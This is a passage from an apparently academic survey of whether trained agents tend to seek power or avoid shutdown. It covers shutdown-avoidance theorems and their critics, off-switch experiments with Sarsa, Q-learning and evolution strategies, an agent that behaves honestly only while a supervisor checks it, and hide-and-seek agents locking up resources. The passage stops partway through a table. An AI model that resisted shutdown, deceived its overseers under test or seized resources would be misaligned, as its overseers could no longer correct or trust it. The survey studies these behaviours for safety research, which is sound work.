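Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study agents whose goals come from training instead of from a shuffle of all possible goals. They define the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. This set usually has more than one member. In CoinRun, a platform game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit its behaviour. When they moved the coin, the agent ran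 past it to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar suppose the agent later enters a new state from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down. Others lead to more new states, some of which it can revisit indefinitely. Training didn't constrain how the agent values any of these states, so swapping their values still gives a goal that fits the training data.

The agent collects the value of the shutdown state only once, but it can collect the value of a revisitable state many times. If shutting down is best for a given goal, swapping these two values therefore produces a goal for which staying on is better, provided that the agent doesn't discount the future too heavily. With $n$ revisitable states that meet this condition, there are $n$ such swaps. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown for a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of its possible goals. This fraction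 is 75% for three states, as in the on/off example, and 99% for 99 states.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" lists several assumptions for later work to relax. One is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. This is doubtful, because the way a network learns may favour some goals heavily over others. The proof also requires the shutdown state to be new to the agent. If developers had shut the agent down during training and rewarded it for cooperating, this would constrain how it values shutdown, and the swaps used in the proof might no longer be allowed.

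Another assumption is that the agent learns a goal, in roughly Ngo and colleagues' sense of an internal representation of favoured outcomes. The agent must then do what is best for that goal in situations where it has no practice. The mathematics still doesn't require search, but it is hard to see how an agent could do this without some general knowledge of what its actions lead to. Of the three theorems, Krakovna and Kramar's is closest to the situation that worries people, an unexpected attempt at shutdown after training. It also fits least well with the outcome-optimization reading, unless that reading includes the assumption that competence extends to new situations.

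### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad objects that the count depends on how one divides the environment into states. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the off branch of the earlier example now leads to nine such states and the on branch still leads to three, random rewards make *off* the better choice three times out of four. One possible response is to accept this result, in which case developers could remove the danger by telling the agent about Dreamland. The other is that a sophisticated agent would see that all nine states amount to much the same thing and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second response, and it seems right. But then we can't predict the agent's choice by counting states, because the choice depends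 on which differences between outcomes matter to the agent.

He also argues that shuffled goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. These rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, which is a claim about how developers build and train agents. Krakovna and Kramar partly support this claim by identifying which values training leaves undetermined, but they still have to assume that the agent's values are drawn at random from those possibilities.

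Thorstad also notes that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires, instead of counting states. If the agent makes a single choice between two acts, its desires are equally likely to favour either one. A bias appears when more choices will follow. In the on/off example, the agent compares the off state with the best of three others, and a random favourite is more likely to be among the three. So Gallow agrees with the theorems that random desires favour keeping choices open.

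He denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing roulette can lead to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. A tendency to keep options open leads an agent to avoid shutdown only when shutdown would close those options. Even a real bias towards an option may leave that option unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

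In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney gives a different argument for survival. An agent that stays on could always do nothing, with roughly the same results as if it had been destroyed, so survival adds options without removing any. In the example, this means the agent can also reach the off state from the on branch, so staying on is at least as good in all 24 arrangements and strictly better in 18. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealization. For instance, an agent that cared about having complied with a shutdown request couldn't satisfy that desire by staying on and doing nothing.

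Gallow and Tarsney both assume an agent that maximizes expected utility. For Gallow, this means weighing outcomes by how likely the agent thinks each would be if it performed a given act, which is predictive knowledge almost by definition. Tarsney's decision trees come with fixed probabilities, and the agent chooses as if it knew them. Neither requires the agent to consider its options one at a time. Omohundro argues that capable systems will come to maximize expected utility because inconsistent preferences waste resources. This would support the assumption that agents maximize expected utility, but Tarsney is sceptical of arguments of this type.

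Tarsney's framework also leaves out preferences about an agent's own conduct, such as an aversion to seeking power. He grants that a strong enough aversion could override any convergent goal. But he replies that if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the overall tendency to seek power may survive. That is reasonable when we really know nothing. Developers who have trained an agent to accept correction know something about it, even if they can't be sure the training worked, and Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents' goals will be anything like random.

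### Is the danger in the plans themselves?

Turner has changed his view of what his theorems imply. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and that such an AI would foresee attempts to turn it off and prepare for them. In January 2026 he argued that such conclusions don't follow without assumptions about how the AI selects its plans. Facts about the world determine which plans are possible and how well each would work, but not which one an agent picks.

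He was answering a claim that Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, had made in 2023. Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random, with shorter plans more likely, from all the plans that would achieve some extremely hard technological goal, such as uploading a human mind. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. On this view, the danger comes from the successful plans themselves, and we needn't know much about the AI that comes up with one.

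Turner replies that Bensinger is describing success-conditioned convergence, meaning that most of the ways an AI could achieve something very hard are dangerous. He distinguishes this from instrumental convergence, which concerns what most *goals* have in common. Either could apply to an AI without the other. For example, if most successful plans for a task are dangerous, an AI with only that task might choose a dangerous plan, regardless of which plans would serve other possible goals.

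Turner argues that success-conditioned convergence also depends on the AI, specifically on how likely it is to choose each successful plan. Suppose the plan most likely to succeed is dangerous and has a 90% chance of success, while the best safe plan has an 80% chance. The ten-point difference is a fact about the world, often called an alignment tax. An AI that maximizes its chance of success will take the dangerous plan, while one that rules out dangerous plans will take the safe one. Counting the other available plans wouldn't tell us which kind of AI we have. The danger lies entirely in the task only if no safe plan exists, and neither Turner nor Bensinger thinks this is the usual case.

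One commenter thought Turner had shown too little, and compared the problem to closing a sliding door between two containers of gas. Hardly any arrangement of the molecules has more than 55% of them on one side. This explains why you won't trap that many, even though a device that tracked the molecules and moved the door very quickly could. Likewise, most successful plans might be so dangerous that counting them gives roughly the right answer for any AI we are likely to build. In that case, pointing out that some AI could in principle choose differently isn't much of a reply. The commenter didn't claim to know whether AI resembles the gas in this respect.

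The analogy holds to the extent that the feature we care about doesn't affect which plan is chosen. Someone closing a door can't pick out particular molecules, whereas developers select AI systems for how they behave as well as for whether they succeed. If that selection is weak, or fails on very hard tasks, Bensinger's count could still be a fair guide. We have to study actual systems to find out how strong it is.

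Another commenter objected to Turner's use of "psychology" for what the counting leaves out. Turner seems to mean little more by it than a probability distribution over policies, and one can often describe such a distribution without describing the computation inside the agent. This limits what we can learn from his argument about the three readings. An AI might avoid dangerous plans because it searches through plans and rejects them, because it knows what they would lead to, or because training gave it habits that never produce them. In Turner's argument, all three count as ways of selecting a plan.

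## Can an agent that does not plan learn to avoid shutdown?

An agent that never plans can still learn to disable its off switch if someone sometimes switches it off during training, the shutdowns reduce its reward, and it happens to try disabling the switch. Researchers established this between 2016 and 2021 with proofs and small experiments. Their simplest agents stored only a table of numbers, so they could not have contained a hidden planner, as a large network might. The researchers also found agents that leave the switch alone. Whether an agent learns to disable the switch can depend on how the training program records an interruption.

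### A corridor and an off switch

After each step, Q-learning moves its stored value $Q(s,a)$ a little towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Sarsa, another model-free method, keeps the same kind of table but has a slightly different rule:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

In the Sarsa rule, $a'$ is the action that the agent takes in the next state $s'$. Q-learning instead uses the highest value stored for any action there, whether or not the agent takes that action. The difference is small as long as the agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but large when somebody else sometimes chooses the action.

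Suppose a robot has to go down a corridor to reach a goal worth 10 points. Half the time, an operator halts it in the corridor, and it gets nothing. Before it sets off, the robot can disable its off switch, which loses it 1 point but prevents anyone from halting it. Rewards are not discounted, and the robot tries every action often enough to learn its value before it gradually stops experimenting.

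The designers might treat the halt as part of the environment, like a door that sometimes jams. When the robot chooses "forward" in the corridor, it then reaches the goal only half the time, so the value of "forward" settles at 5, the average of 10 and 0. Entering the corridor gives no reward, so the direct route is also worth 5. Disabling the switch gives a reward of -1 and then leads to a certain 10, for a total of 9. Q-learning and Sarsa therefore both disable the switch.

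Alternatively, the operator might halt the robot by forcing an action on it. The robot now has two actions in the corridor, "forward" and "stop", and half the time the operator replaces its choice with "stop". The training program records the action the robot actually carried out. Every recorded "forward" led to the goal, so "forward" is worth 10, and every "stop" ended the run with nothing, so "stop" is worth 0. Q-learning values the direct route at the higher of these, 10. That is more than the 9 for disabling the switch, so Q-learning leaves the switch alone. Sarsa uses the value of whichever action came next, which was "forward" only half the time, so it values the direct route at 5 and disables the switch.

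Sarsa can make the change quickly. Suppose both robots practised before the operator started intervening, so that each has stored 10 for the direct route and 9 for disabling, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The first halt lowers Sarsa's value for the direct route to 9 and the second lowers it to 8.1, so on its next run it disables the switch. The same two halts leave Q-learning's value at 10. Sarsa changes route because the direct one has recently brought less reward, although nothing in its table describes the operator or predicts a halt.

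Q-learning tolerates the switch because it overestimates how much reward it will get. It values the direct route at 10, but the operator halts it half the time, so it averages 5 when it could have had 9. This robot therefore isn't a counterexample to the outcome-optimization reading, because it doesn't reliably get the best outcome available.

### Safe interruptibility

The theory behind the example comes from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They wanted a learning agent that people could interrupt repeatedly without teaching it to prevent or seek interruptions. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

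"Safely Interruptible Agents" opens with the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. These interruptions give the robot more reason to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to prefer the work outside. The robot could learn to avoid shutdown without disabling a switch, just by avoiding the work during which people shut it down, and an observer might not recognise this as resistance.

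Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to force actions on the agent, so that an interruption looks to the learning algorithm like the agent's own decision to behave differently for a while. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what the operator makes it do, the agent's actual behaviour is a mixture:

$$\theta\, I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta\, I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

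Here $I(s)$ is how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\theta$ caps the probability that one takes effect. The cap has to start below 1, because if the operator stopped the robot every time it entered the corridor, the robot would never learn what was at the other end. The cap can rise towards 1 as the agent learns.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible under this scheme, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state, but that Sarsa is not. In the paper's counterexample, one course of action is worth 2 without interruptions and another is worth 1.8. Interruptions at least half the time bring the better one below 1.75, so Sarsa chooses the other. A slightly modified method, Safe Sarsa, fixes this. When the operator overrides the agent, Safe Sarsa updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's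 own policy instead of the one the operator forced. In the corridor, it would use "forward" even after a halt, value the direct route at 10 and leave the switch alone.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealized planner, which no real computer could run, can be made safely interruptible. The planner goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments, finds the first that fits everything it has observed, and follows the best policy for that environment, with occasional periods of random exploration. They offer it as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward, a concern they trace to Omohundro and Bostrom. So an agent can plan extremely well without resisting interruption, while a Sarsa agent with a small table learns to resist it.

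The planner tolerates interruptions because it plans as though there will be no more. An agent with a good model of the people around it might learn how often they override its actions, and could then take that into account in its plans. Ignoring interruptions also has practical drawbacks. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people interrupt at two o'clock every morning. Its operators would want it to leave its work in a convenient state beforehand, which it can't do if it always acts as if it won't be interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

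### Agents that can reach the button

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a small computer game. An agent moves around a grid and receives 50 points for reaching a goal, less 1 point for every step. Its path leads through a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. It can prevent this by first detouring to a button that disables the interruption.

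*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the game and gives step counts for both routes. An uninterrupted direct run takes 8 steps and scores 42, while the detour takes 12 steps and scores 38. An interrupted run scores -100. The direct route therefore averages -29, so an agent that maximizes its score will press the button.

Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning methods. A2C adjusts its policy directly from the actions it takes, and Rainbow is a more elaborate version of Q-learning. They trained each method 20 times, for a million steps each time, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

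Whether an agent resists shutdown can depend on which action its code records, and Rainbow's result depended on a small change of this kind. When the agent chose to go left at the interruption tile, the interruption made it go up instead. Leike and colleagues had to make Rainbow learn from "up", the action it took. If it had learned from "left", the interruptions would have counted against its own choice, as they do in the corridor when the halt is part of the environment.

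Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms does not explain the contrast, as the gridworld paper had claimed. On-policy methods learn the value of the policy they are following, while off-policy methods can learn about a better policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt use a general model in which the action an agent carries out may differ, for any reason, from the one its policy chose, and run four algorithms on a version of the off-switch game. Ordinary Sarsa disables the switch, but Virtual Sarsa, which is also on-policy and works like Safe Sarsa, leaves it alone, as Q-learning does.

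The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, also disables the switch. It tries variations on a policy, measures the total reward each one collects, and shifts towards those that did well. It doesn't store values for individual actions or use information about how one state leads to another. In the corridor, policies that go straight ahead average 5 points and policies that disable the switch average 9, regardless of how the designers record the halt. The table gives the value each method would assign to the two routes; for the evolution strategy, this is the average reward it measures. A method leaves the switch alone only if its value for the direct route is above 9.

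| Method | Direct route, halt as part of the environment | Direct route, halt as a forced action | Disabling first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Sarsa | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Safe Sarsa | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Evolution strategy | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The evolution strategy is good evidence for the outcome-optimization reading. It selects policies purely by how well they perform, which is enough to produce an agent that disables its switch. Langlois and Everitt conclude more generally that reinforcement learning is usually assumed to lead to reward-maximizing behaviour, but that this assumption often fails when people modify an agent's actions. It fails for the methods that leave the switch alone.

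This failure leads to bad behaviour in another of the gridworlds, where the agent can drink whisky on its way to some gold. Drinking it earns a few points but makes most of the agent's later moves random. The methods that ignore the off switch also drink the whisky, because their estimates don't include the loss of control over later moves. Designers can get good behaviour in both games by deciding case by case which kinds of interference to record as forced actions, but they have to know in advance which kinds the agent should ignore.

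### Deception without foresight

In Langlois and Everitt's third test, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Either way, it can do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In reality, the agent gets 2 points for doing the task honestly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. In simulation, it gets 0 and 1. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent loses 3 points.

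Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and exploited the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them. Ordinary Sarsa stayed in simulation, where nobody was checking, and exploited the flaw for 1 point. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Each method gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt compare the evolution strategy's policy to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates while it is under test so that it can misbehave later. They suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable, even though they earn less reward, because their misbehaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

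The agent that fooled its supervisor had only a few numbers for each state, which set how likely it was to take each action. It had no representation of the supervisor. It found the deceptive policy because training repeated the whole sequence a great many times, from the supervisor's check to the reward for getting past it. The evolution strategy needed far more data than the other methods to find this policy. Ngo and colleagues describe a different kind of deception, in which an agent behaves well until training ends. The payoff comes afterward, so trial and error during training can't reinforce it.

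### Longer lives and switches out of reach

These are old experiments on tiny problems, but the basic result still holds for newer methods. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter episodes. In one of their gridworlds, the agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that standard reinforcement learning agents often learn to press the button, because a longer episode lets them collect more coins.

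Cullen and colleagues designed a reward that penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing the same episode length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random while collecting as many coins as it can in the time it has. Thorstad objects that this can greatly reduce how much the agent achieves. Even if pressing the button gave the agent time to collect a thousand more coins, it would still pick its episode length at random. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how dangerous the agent would otherwise be, and he thinks the arguments that the danger is catastrophic need more support.

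Recent guidance for developers relies less on what the agent has learned about interruptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with. If none of the agent's actions affect the switch, training can't reinforce disabling the switch. But such a mechanism wouldn't stop the warehouse robot from staying indoors.

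### Locking up the ramps

The off-switch tests give the agent a single obstacle and a single way to remove it. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Carlsmith uses as an example of machines discovering the value of resources, is much more complex. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, placed two teams in a simulated space containing boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders gained 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The reward did not depend on touching objects.

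At first, the agents just ran away and chased each other. The teams then developed a series of strategies, each a response to what the other side had learned:

1. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place.
2. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters.
3. Some 10 million episodes later, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area first and lock them there.
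4. By about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter.
5. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

Locking up the ramps is close to what people mean by power-seeking. The hiders take exclusive control of something their opponents need, and they do it during a preparation phase, when the seekers can't move and nobody receives any reward. The benefit comes only later, so an observer who saw just one game from late in training might easily conclude that the hiders had thought ahead.

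Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard model-free method, but a network trained this way may still learn to plan, as the Sokoban network described earlier seems to have done. The hide-and-seek agents had a memory and a network with 1.6 million parameters, and some of them may have learned to predict what the seekers would do with a ramp. The experiment therefore shows that training without a built-in model can lead agents to take control of resources. The table-based Sarsa agent is clearer evidence about agents with no predictive knowledge at all, although what it learned is far less impressive.

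The order of events fits an explanation in terms of habit. The hiders started locking the ramps only after the seekers had been using them to break in for millions of episodes. When Baker and colleagues varied the environment less during training, fewer of the stages appeared. They also tested whether agents trained on hide-and-seek would learn other tasks faster, such as keeping track of hidden objects or building simple structures. The agents learned several of these tasks faster, but not drastically so, and Baker and colleagues concluded that much of what the agents had learned was entangled and hard to adapt. The agents' behavior looks more like skill at one game than a general tendency to gather resources, though the tests did not measure that tendency directly.

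### Are power-seeking habits among the useful ones?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply similar reasoning to much more capable systems. They are answering the objection that such a system might not pursue any overall goal. Its behaviour might instead come from many competing heuristics, or rules of thumb, each active in certain contexts. Reward would have strengthened some of these during training without ever becoming something the system aimed at. Their first reply is that a generally intelligent system would almost certainly be able to plan, because planning is such a flexible way of solving problems. But they also consider a system that can't plan, even internally, and argue that it might still be dangerous:

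1. Training selects heuristics for their usefulness.
2. Seeking power is useful for a wide range of goals. Here they cite the theorem by Turner and colleagues that it is optimal for most reward functions.
3. So the heuristics that survive training may well include dangerous forms of power-seeking.

As an example, they add that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and that some might do so because of learned heuristics that power over others serves personal goals.

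The experiments support the general idea, since disabling the switch was useful and both Sarsa and the evolution strategy came to do it without planning. But they don't support the use of the theorem. An optimal policy contains the best action for every state, including states the agent has never visited, whereas a heuristic becomes established only if the agent has tried it and been rewarded. Suppose the numbers in Sarsa's table all start at zero and the robot never happens to disable its switch. It will learn that the direct route is worth 5, keep its initial 0 for disabling, and go on walking into the corridor indefinitely. Disabling is still the better choice, but the robot can't learn that from being halted.

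Recent work on language models has found the same limit. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines how readily models abandon a familiar action that has stopped working. Before reinforcement learning, they switched about as often as their training data did. Reinforcement learning then moved them towards the best policy, so that they switched more when switching helped and less when it didn't, but only if they were already trying the right action. When the researchers made switching rare in the training data, reinforcement learning made it even rarer.

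The limit becomes severe for long sequences of actions. If gaining some form of power takes ten unfamiliar steps in a row, only the last step is rewarded, and an agent happens to take the right step one time in twenty, it will complete the sequence about once in ten trillion attempts. Hide-and-seek shows how training can get around this. The hiders could learn the strategy of locking up every ramp and box in stages, because building a shelter earned reward even before they needed to defend it against ramps. A habit-driven agent could gain a good deal of power in this way, especially if it kept learning after deployment, but only if there were a path on which each stage was rewarded and the agent were in training while it followed that path.

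The human example is weaker than it looks, because people can plan, and someone who would seize control of the world if it were safe to do so has probably thought about what they would do with it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge in a footnote that some people might make such plans, and say that this would support their first reply, that a generally intelligent system would plan. But it would also weaken their second reply, since the example would no longer show what heuristics can do by themselves. Also, nobody has learned to take over humanity by practising it, so if heuristics are responsible, people must be extending to the whole world something they learned in families, schools and workplaces.

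How far a trained system extends its habits to new situations is therefore crucial, and the agents in early experiments did this poorly. In one gridworld, Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by a single cell. Both A2C and Rainbow behaved erratically, sometimes running straight into the lava. These were small networks trained on a single map, so the results are weak evidence of how a large modern network would behave. A tabular agent does no better, because each new state has its own entry, which starts out untrained.

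Thorstad argues that today's leading models generalize. In his example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, because it has learned about theft and doesn't need separate training for each kind of snake. He likewise expects a trained agent to recognise a new shutdown request, and to honour it if it has learned to honour such requests. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent's behaviour in a new situation is entirely undetermined by its training. But bad habits can generalize too, so an agent that learned in training to work around interruptions might also work around an unfamiliar kind of off switch.

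## Does competence at long tasks imply a learned world model?

The Sarsa agent that learned to disable its off switch had one task in one small world, so a table of numbers was enough. An agent that can do many different tasks, including some it has never practised, seems to need more. Perhaps no agent can be broadly competent without learning how the world responds to its actions. If so, the outcome-optimization reading, which requires only reliable results, would cover the same general-purpose agents as the predictive-knowledge reading, and the two would differ only on narrow agents.

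The idea goes back at least to the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which appeared to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller follows a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. Their own theorem goes from how well an agent does at a range of goals to the transition probabilities of its environment.

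### Goals with many stages

The theorem is about goal-conditioned agents, which choose actions based on their observations and a given goal. The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot succeeds if it carries out a fixed series of repairs, each with the right result, or if it finds an engineer and reports the fault. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of stages in its longest sequence.

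The agent doesn't have to be optimal. It has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any policy could have. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ must succeed at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then work out an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

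$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time ($P = 0.5$) and an agent with $\delta = 0$, the error is at most about 0.22 at $n = 11$ and about 0.07 at $n = 101$. With $\delta = 0.5$, the bound at $n = 101$ is 0.10. With $\delta = 0.9$, the bound reaches 0.10 at $n = 501$. An agent can therefore fail most of the time and still have to know its world well, as long as the goals are long and it always achieves its guaranteed fraction of the best possible success rate.

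For a rare event with $P = 0.01$, the limit on the error at $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0$ is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions. Such an agent could miss an interruption that follows some action one time in a hundred.

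### Bets that reveal probabilities

The proof uses the first move an agent makes when given either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. A robot succeeds if it presses a red button, then pushes the door ten times, and the door opens at most $k$ times. It also succeeds if it presses a blue button instead, then pushes the door ten times, and the door opens *more* than $k$ times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should choose whichever result is likelier, and the button it presses shows which one it chose.

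| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings (red) | Chance of more than $k$ (blue) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal robot presses blue for every $k$ up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. Someone who knows nothing about the door can set the robot this goal for each value of $k$, find the switch at 7, and estimate that the door opens 7 times in 10. A robot with $\delta = 0.5$ may take the worse bet if its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. In the table, this condition holds at $k = 6$ and $k = 7$ but not at 5 or 8, so the robot first switches to red at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

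More pushes give a more precise estimate. Each push takes two stages, one to reach the door and push it and another for the result. The button adds one more stage, so depth 11 allows five pushes and depth 101 allows 50. The agent needs to be competent only at a small family of these bets, but it must be able to return to the door and try again.

Richens and colleagues also prove that a world model can't be recovered from the choices of an agent that optimizes only what happens at the next step. To be in a certain room one step from now, the agent needs to know only which action is likeliest to get it there. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so nobody could infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. At most, one could infer a ranking of actions, which isn't enough to predict what will happen. Turner and colleagues' theorem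 gave no reason to expect such a short-sighted agent to avoid shutdown either, so the standard case for power-seeking doesn't cover agents that need no world model because they look only one step ahead.

### Trying it out, and weaker assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. They ran a simplified extraction procedure that set goals for the agents but had no access to their internals. For agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth up to 10, the recovered probabilities were wrong by 0.171 on average. With 10,000 steps, the error fell to 0.066, and deeper goals, of 200 stages or more, reduced it to 0.031. Deeper goals barely reduced the error for the least experienced agents, presumably because those agents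 had little more knowledge to extract.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. But the agents were model-based by design, since each one learned a model and planned with it. The experiment shows that outsiders can recover a model from an agent that has one. It provides no evidence that model-free training produces a model, so that claim depends on the theorem alone.

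Three papers from 2026 relax its assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average one, which is more realistic, but the guaranteed limit on the error is then never lower than that average. If the agent falls short by 5% on average, the limit stays above 0.05 however deep the goals are.

The original proof also assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption but needs $\delta$ below 0.5, because a robot that tossed a coin between the red and blue buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success. Its choices would reveal nothing about the door. The error limit is looser, at about 0.11 instead of 0.07 for $P = 0.5$, 50 pushes and $\delta = 0$. Cifuentes also shows that simpler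 bets are enough, such as whether the door will open $r$ times in a row or stay shut $s$ times in a row.

Cifuentes extends the result to agents that can't observe the full state. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can see them. After pressing a button, the robot can do no better than wander at random until it has happened to push the door often enough, and it may succeed without ever finding out. The robot uses all its knowledge in making the first choice. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

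Most real agents learn from what they or their trainers can observe, so goals that refer to observations are more relevant. Nayebi finds that doing well at such goals does not in general reveal the transition probabilities, because different hidden worlds can look the same on every goal up to a given depth. The agent does need a memory that distinguishes histories with different futures, at least where its goals test the difference.

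Competence at long tasks may not imply much of a world model. Suppose two office buildings have identical lobbies, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that reliably gets out of both must remember, when it reaches the lobby, which building it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. But a single bit of memory would be enough here, and it wouldn't describe the layout of either building. To recover the transition probabilities, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the agent's memory contains enough to estimate the value of many extra goals, each testing a prediction one step ahead.

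### Encoding a model and using one

Suppose a lookup table lists the right button for every value of $k$. Anyone could use it to work out that the door opens 70% of the time, so the table encodes that fact, but nothing in it calculates with the number 0.7. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they explicitly leave open whether the agent uses that model for planning or anything else. Their theorem therefore doesn't support the explicit-search reading. Evidence that a trained network searches has to come from looking inside it, as with the Sokoban agent.

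The two delivery robots differ in how they adapt when the world changes. If somebody oils the door so that it opens 95% of the time, the robot that consults a single stored estimate for every bet has to revise only that number, while the robot that uses a table has to replace its entries one by one. Before the change, an observer could have recovered the same model from both robots.

This matters for the behaviour claim because the chess robot can foresee what unplugging would do only by combining a new fact with what it already knows. A policy that only encodes the facts of its training environment might not do this.

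Still, an agent that is competent at everything is unlikely to rely on a lookup table. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth $n$ grows doubly exponentially with $n$ (the exponent itself grows exponentially). No network could store a separate answer for each goal. To do well at all of them, a network would presumably have to work out its answers from something more compact, and a reusable model of the environment is the obvious candidate. This argument is plausible, but it depends on the network's limited size, which the theorem doesn't mention.

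### Good predictions from a bad map

Some trained networks seem to contradict the theorem. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions between Manhattan intersections (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*). Given a new starting point and destination, a network trained on shortest routes produced the shortest route 97% of the time.

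They then checked whether the network behaved as if it had one consistent map. If two routes lead to the same intersection, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different places, some continuations should be allowed after one route but not the other. They also sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one to force a detour. The table compares the network trained on shortest routes with another trained on random walks through the city.

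| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
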